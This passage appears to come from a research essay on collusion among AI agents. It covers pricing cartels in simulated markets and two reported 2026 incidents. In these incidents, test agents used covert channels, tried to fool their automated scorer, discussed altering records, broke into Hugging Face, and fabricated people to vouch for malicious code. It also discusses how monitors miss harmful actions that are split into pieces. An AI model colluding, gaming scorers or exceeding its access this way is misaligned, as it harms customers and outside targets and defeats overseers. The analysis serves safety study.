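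Caring about the total helps less with division, because every way of dividing all 10 units has the same total. It gives an agent no reason to prefer 5 to 7, but it does give the agent more reason to lower its demand when it fears that both will get nothing. A selfish partner that knows this can demand more, so Huang and colleagues also call for ways to certify to other agents that an agent is cooperative.

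## Collusion among similar agents against people

An agent that gives weight to the total payoff, as Huang and colleagues propose, is a good partner, but whether it is good for anyone else depends on whose payoffs it counts. Suppose two rival shops are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means keeping prices high. If both cooperate, they get 4 between them instead of 2, but their customers lose 3. Cooperating raises the total by 2 if the agent counts only the shops, but reduces it by 1 if the agent also counts the customers.

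Nearly everything that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude against customers, who aren't players in the game. A habit that leads two copies to choose the same file format can also lead them to choose the same price. An agent that expects its copy to decide as it does has less reason to fear that the copy will undercut it. Binding contracts, which produced the most cooperation in CoopEval, would be cartel agreements if rival sellers signed them. A developer who trains agents to do well in such games may therefore be training them to collude, unless the training also considers its effects on people outside the game.

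### How sellers keep prices high

In Anthropic's simulated market, groups of three to eight sellers agreed on price floors by the third round if they had a private channel, and matched prices even without one. In the first round, one agent with the channel argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche.

Anthropic attributes the collusion to agents behaving alike. But these sellers were also going to meet again, which would give even sellers with nothing in common a reason to keep prices high.

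Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost. Buyers go to the cheapest seller and divide evenly if prices are tied. Let the sellers' total profit at the agreed price be 1 per round, so each gets 1/*n* by keeping to the agreement. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost the whole 1 for one round, but then the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything again. The discount factor, δ, is the value a seller puts on a unit of profit next round compared with a unit now. Keeping to the agreement is worth (1/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals (1/*n*) / (1 − δ). This is at least 1 when

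δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 2/3 to sustain collusion, and eight need at least 7/8. If δ is treated as the chance of another round, the market has to last at least three rounds on average for three sellers and eight rounds for eight sellers.

Most shops would meet this condition easily. A shop that sets prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so its discount factor is very close to 1. Rivals have more trouble settling on a price without talking, noticing who has undercut it, and making the threat of a price war believable. The formula assumes they can do all three, and it does not depend on whether the sellers are alike.

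### Similarity in a single round

Without a next round, even a similarity score *b* of 0.9 can fail to keep prices high, although two agents have reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma once *b* is above 1/2. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product, and buyers will pay up to $20. If both charge $20, each earns an average of $5 per buyer. If one seller cuts its price to $19.99, its rival makes the same change with probability *b*, and each earns half a cent less than $5. Otherwise the rival stays at $20, and the undercutter gets every buyer and earns $9.99. With *b* = 0.9, undercutting yields $5.49 on average, compared with $5 when both charge $20.

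A one-cent cut pays whenever *b* is below about 0.999. If sellers could cut prices by any amount, however small, undercutting would pay for every *b* below 1, because two sellers who both undercut lose almost nothing. Two agents who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, lose half of what they had. A seller who undercuts therefore risks very little for the chance that the rival won't follow.

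No lower price is stable either. With *b* = 0.9, a seller that returns to $20 can expect to earn $4.50, because its rival will probably return too. That is more than it would earn by staying at any shared price below $19. The theory therefore predicts no stable price, as in the service game with quality levels.

Similarity can still make repeated collusion easier. Suppose that when one seller undercuts, all the others undercut in the same round with probability *b*, and otherwise none of them does. Undercutting then captures the whole market less often, and collusion requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/(*n* − *b*(*n* − 1)).

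| Sellers | Discount factor needed if *b* = 0 | If *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

This would matter for sellers that rarely meet, such as firms bidding for a large contract every few years. Shops that set prices daily already meet the condition without any similarity. Similarity could help them only in other ways, perhaps by leading them to the same price without discussion or by helping each predict how the others will react.

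### Markets with one model and with several

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating, and varied which models ran them. The models were small ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Buyers had some preference between the products, so they didn't all choose the cheapest. Lee scored the sellers' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

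| Sellers | Average collusion score | Runs in which prices settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 16 |
| Two GPT with two of another model | −0.11 to 0.35 | 1 to 3 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 5 |

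Markets with a single model averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The market with one of each model scored much lower, but that gap isn't significant either after Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. That market also included a GPT seller, and no market with GPT settled more than a quarter of the time. Gemini and Claude colluded more with each other than either did with copies of itself.

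Sharing a model isn't enough for sellers to collude successfully. Four copies of GPT with identical instructions never settled on a price, and in most runs their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. The sellers still earned less on average than they would have by competing.

Sellers running on the same model still shared habits. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before any of them had seen a rival's price. Both prices were too high, since the most profitable common price was 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the sellers stayed at 3.00, which was bad for buyers and earned each seller less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

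The sellers also behaved quite differently from those in the textbook condition, who respond to undercutting with a price war. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. A seller that knew this could probably have undercut them for a long time. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, and Claude more than Gemini, although Gemini did the most to keep prices high. A regulator that punished whichever seller raised prices would often miss the one that profited most.

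*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of difference between two sellers, mostly using versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Same model, both patient | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
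| A language model and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |

Using models of different sizes made almost no difference to the final price, though the sellers took longer to reach it. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. But giving one seller a shorter time horizon, which takes only a change of instructions, more than halved the markup. For this kind of collusion, having the same goals and data seems to matter more than running on the same model.

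Keppo and colleagues also tested larger groups of patient sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The textbook condition gets stricter as sellers join, which fits the fall from three to five but doesn't explain why three sellers kept prices higher than two did. In Anthropic's market, by contrast, groups of up to eight colluded. The two experiments used different models and markets, so neither gives a general limit on how many copies can keep prices up.

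In *Institutional AI* (2026), pairs of sellers chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. According to Lee's summary, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running on the same model. With no rules, half of the runs reached the most severe levels of collusion. Telling the agents not to collude lowered this share only to 44%, while rules that an outside system enforced with penalties lowered it to 6%.

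None of these markets had real customers, but Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They found that margins rose where both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. This suggests that automation on both sides matters, though it doesn't show whether the two stations needed the same software.

The market evidence supports the claim that some models collude readily, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that copies of the same model are especially prone to collude. If a model that colludes readily becomes popular, many markets will have high prices, and replacing half the sellers with another model may not lower them.

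### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Colluding sellers know they have rivals, but in two incidents in July 2026, agents with no reason to deal with one another found each other and worked together.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but OpenAI says in its technical report that agents found an unintended way to leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. They also reached the public internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it replaced the affected credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement.

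The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

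The agents were mainly trying to pass their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that program worked. When they discussed altering the records of their own actions, the reasoning METR saw was always about tricking the automated scorer, never about deceiving people. The agents already had answers the scorer would have accepted, but they mistakenly believed it would check how they had obtained them.

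*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a smaller case. AISI, which tests advanced models for the government, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

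One agent in the exercise also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind. Anderson describes Mythos 5 agents using accounts that other agents had created, so this was probably at least partly cooperation between copies.

Both cases fit the definition of collusion, since the agents defeated the purpose of testing them separately, and both targeted outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests. Neither was a plot against overseers of the kind Hubinger worried about, in which similar systems wait until they can all misbehave at once. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and a security alert in June led staff to an agent message board, but staff let the test continue and didn't act on these warnings in time.

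### Coordination, imitation and correlated failure

Many agents can come to do the same wrong thing in several ways. They may coordinate deliberately, exchanging messages and acting on what they agreed. They may imitate one another. Or the same training and the same situation may lead each of them to the same act without any contact.

The records from OpenAI contain clear signs of coordination. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left to run these experiments, and sometimes pressed them hard. Imitation alone wouldn't explain this division of labour, and an agent acting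 independently would have no reason to risk its own task for others.

But the agents also imitated one another. Anderson quotes one that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. Some of what looks like imitation, though, was independent invention by agents that shared a way of thinking. When the message board became crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent created one too, apparently without having seen the first. This time the idea spread by imitation, and METR traced a later agent that explicitly copied it.

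Lee's sellers are a clearer example of agents acting alike without contact. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 before seeing any other seller's price, so they could not have agreed on that price or copied it from each other.

An experiment could separate the three by randomly assigning agents to different levels of contact and recording how often they misbehave.

| Level of contact | Separate failures | Imitation | Coordination |
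|---|---|---|---|
| None | As common as ever | Rare | Rare |
| Agents see what peers do but can't send messages | No change | Much more common | Little change |
| Agents can also exchange messages | No change | Little further change | Much more common, with agents taking different roles |

To measure the effect of similarity, researchers would repeat the experiment with peers from another model family. If an agent follows those peers' suggestions as readily as it follows a copy's, similarity isn't the cause.

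Random assignment is important because the agents in the OpenAI incident had in effect selected themselves. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, and that over 90% of them soon joined it. That rate may partly reflect selection rather than peer influence, because these agents were probably the most willing to begin with. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. METR couldn't rerun the main model to check, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

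AISI found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, since most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents built on what it had left. The counts are therefore not good estimates of how the models differ, and the nine runs may reflect far fewer than nine separate decisions to break the rules.

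The distinction also affects what developers should do, because closing a message channel prevents coordination and limits imitation but does nothing about agents that fail in the same way separately. Anderson gives the example of a company's shared code, which many agents may read. If something in it causes one copy to misbehave, it may affect all the others too, even if they never communicate. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that bad behaviour spreading from agent to agent is currently easy to mitigate. If that holds up, failures that happen without contact between agents may be the harder problem.

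### What else could explain the incidents

OpenAI explains the behaviour mainly by what the agents had learned in training. It trains its leading models to divide work among subagents, which exchange information through an official tool. During training, some agents began to use improvised channels even when that tool was off, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also trained this model while an earlier message board existed.

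Shared weights still played a part, because every copy inherited the same tendency to seek out other agents. But on this account the danger comes from the tendency itself, so two unrelated models that had both learned it might also have used the board together, and copies of a model that had never learned it might have left the board alone. Anderson thinks it would be less worrying if subagent training explains most of the behaviour than if agents have learned to recruit others as a general strategy for getting things done. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat similarly, so it would help to know whether Anthropic trains its models in the same way.

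The task also mattered a great deal. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents weren't competing, and a general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them, so they had little reason to defect. Any group of agents with the same impossible assignment and a way to talk would have had the same incentive.

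The same model can behave very differently in another setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside their task in this test. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. The weights were the same, so the weights alone can't explain the behaviour.

Similarity probably made the cooperation smoother. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, even when they seemed to lack context, and suggests that this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Some agents with identical tasks called each other "exact duplicates" and formed teams. When one of them met a duplicate with a much larger budget, it handed over its notes and let the duplicate take over its research. But similarity didn't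 stop the agents from overwriting one another's work, ignoring requests to wait or accidentally impersonating one another.

Agents that aren't alike can also collude. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in competitive games a secret advantage, such as a private channel, to share with one partner, and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. They often chose partners from other developers. When the advantage was a set of secret hints, GPT-4.1 picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% of the offers it accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked GPT-4.1 in 99%.

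Most of GPT-4.1's alliances never formed because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every invitation. But Claude accepted the private channel every time when Zeng and Rudzicz described it in neutral words. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutral offers. A model's refusal to do something described as unfair in its instructions is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the same act without that label. The experiment shows that agents from different families are willing to collude, but it does not show that they are as willing as copies of the same model.

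Training can also create a tendency to collude where a model had none. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated competition between shops after Anthropic trained it to resist adversarial agents and run businesses. When Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. A developer can therefore make all copies of its model more or less collusive without making them more alike.

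### Monitors from another model family

Developers often use one model to monitor another. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agent, as it usually is already, and ideally come from a different model family, which is less common. He argues that anything in the agent's context that leads it to misbehave may also affect a similar monitor, which has to read the same text. He offers no measurements to support this argument.

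METR's experience points the same way. Its investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might even have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

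METR saw no specific sign that the analysts lied, but couldn't rule it out. It also had no analyst from another developer for comparison. A model from any family might adopt the viewpoint of a transcript millions of words long, so the episode is a good reason to worry about AI monitors in general but only weak evidence that similarity was to blame.

How much a dissimilar monitor helps depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the developer's existing monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the second monitor is a copy that misses the same actions as the first, 10% still get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second monitor still catches nearly half of what the first one misses.

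Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that 1% is too optimistic. But they studied multiple-choice questions. Nobody seems to have measured how often monitors from different families miss the same harmful behaviour by agents, which is the number a developer would need. Overlap in exam answers is a poor substitute, because a monitor can fully understand a harmful act and still excuse it.

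A monitor from another family can be worth adding even if it is somewhat weaker. If it misses 20% of harmful actions and the correlation is again 0.5, about 8% get past both monitors, which is worse than 5.5% but better than the 10% with a second copy. However, someone has to investigate its extra false alarms.

A dissimilar monitor may also understand the agents less well. Potter and colleagues found that less similar models did worse in a game of one-word hints, and the agents on OpenAI's message board wrote in dense abbreviations that other copies seemed to grasp immediately. A copy might understand such messages best but also be the most likely to sympathise with them. A developer could have a copy explain the messages and a dissimilar model judge them, but this would work only if the copy explained them honestly.

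Developers may also be reluctant to show a competitor's model how their own models reason. OpenAI limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, citing its intellectual property. A developer could avoid this problem by running another developer's open-weight model on its own computers, though the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

The monitor's model family may matter less than whether there is a monitor at all. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, but it wasn't running during the tests. OpenAI later tried the system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The system is OpenAI's own, so catching this behaviour doesn't seem to have required a monitor from outside the family. But the agents weren't trying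 to get past such a reviewer, and they might have been harder to catch if they had known about it.

The material a monitor reviews can also matter more than the model it runs on. Anderson describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers split their work into harmless-looking pieces among separate Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the pieces as harmful. A monitor from another model family would probably have done no better if it had reviewed one piece at a time.

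Ordinary security software and people are the monitors least like a language model. At AISI, general network monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer, and staff started reading the agent's activity within minutes. They ended every run within about an hour of discovering the malicious code. By then, the agent that set off the alert had been contacting real people for some time, and AISI says monitoring built for the exercise could have stopped it sooner.
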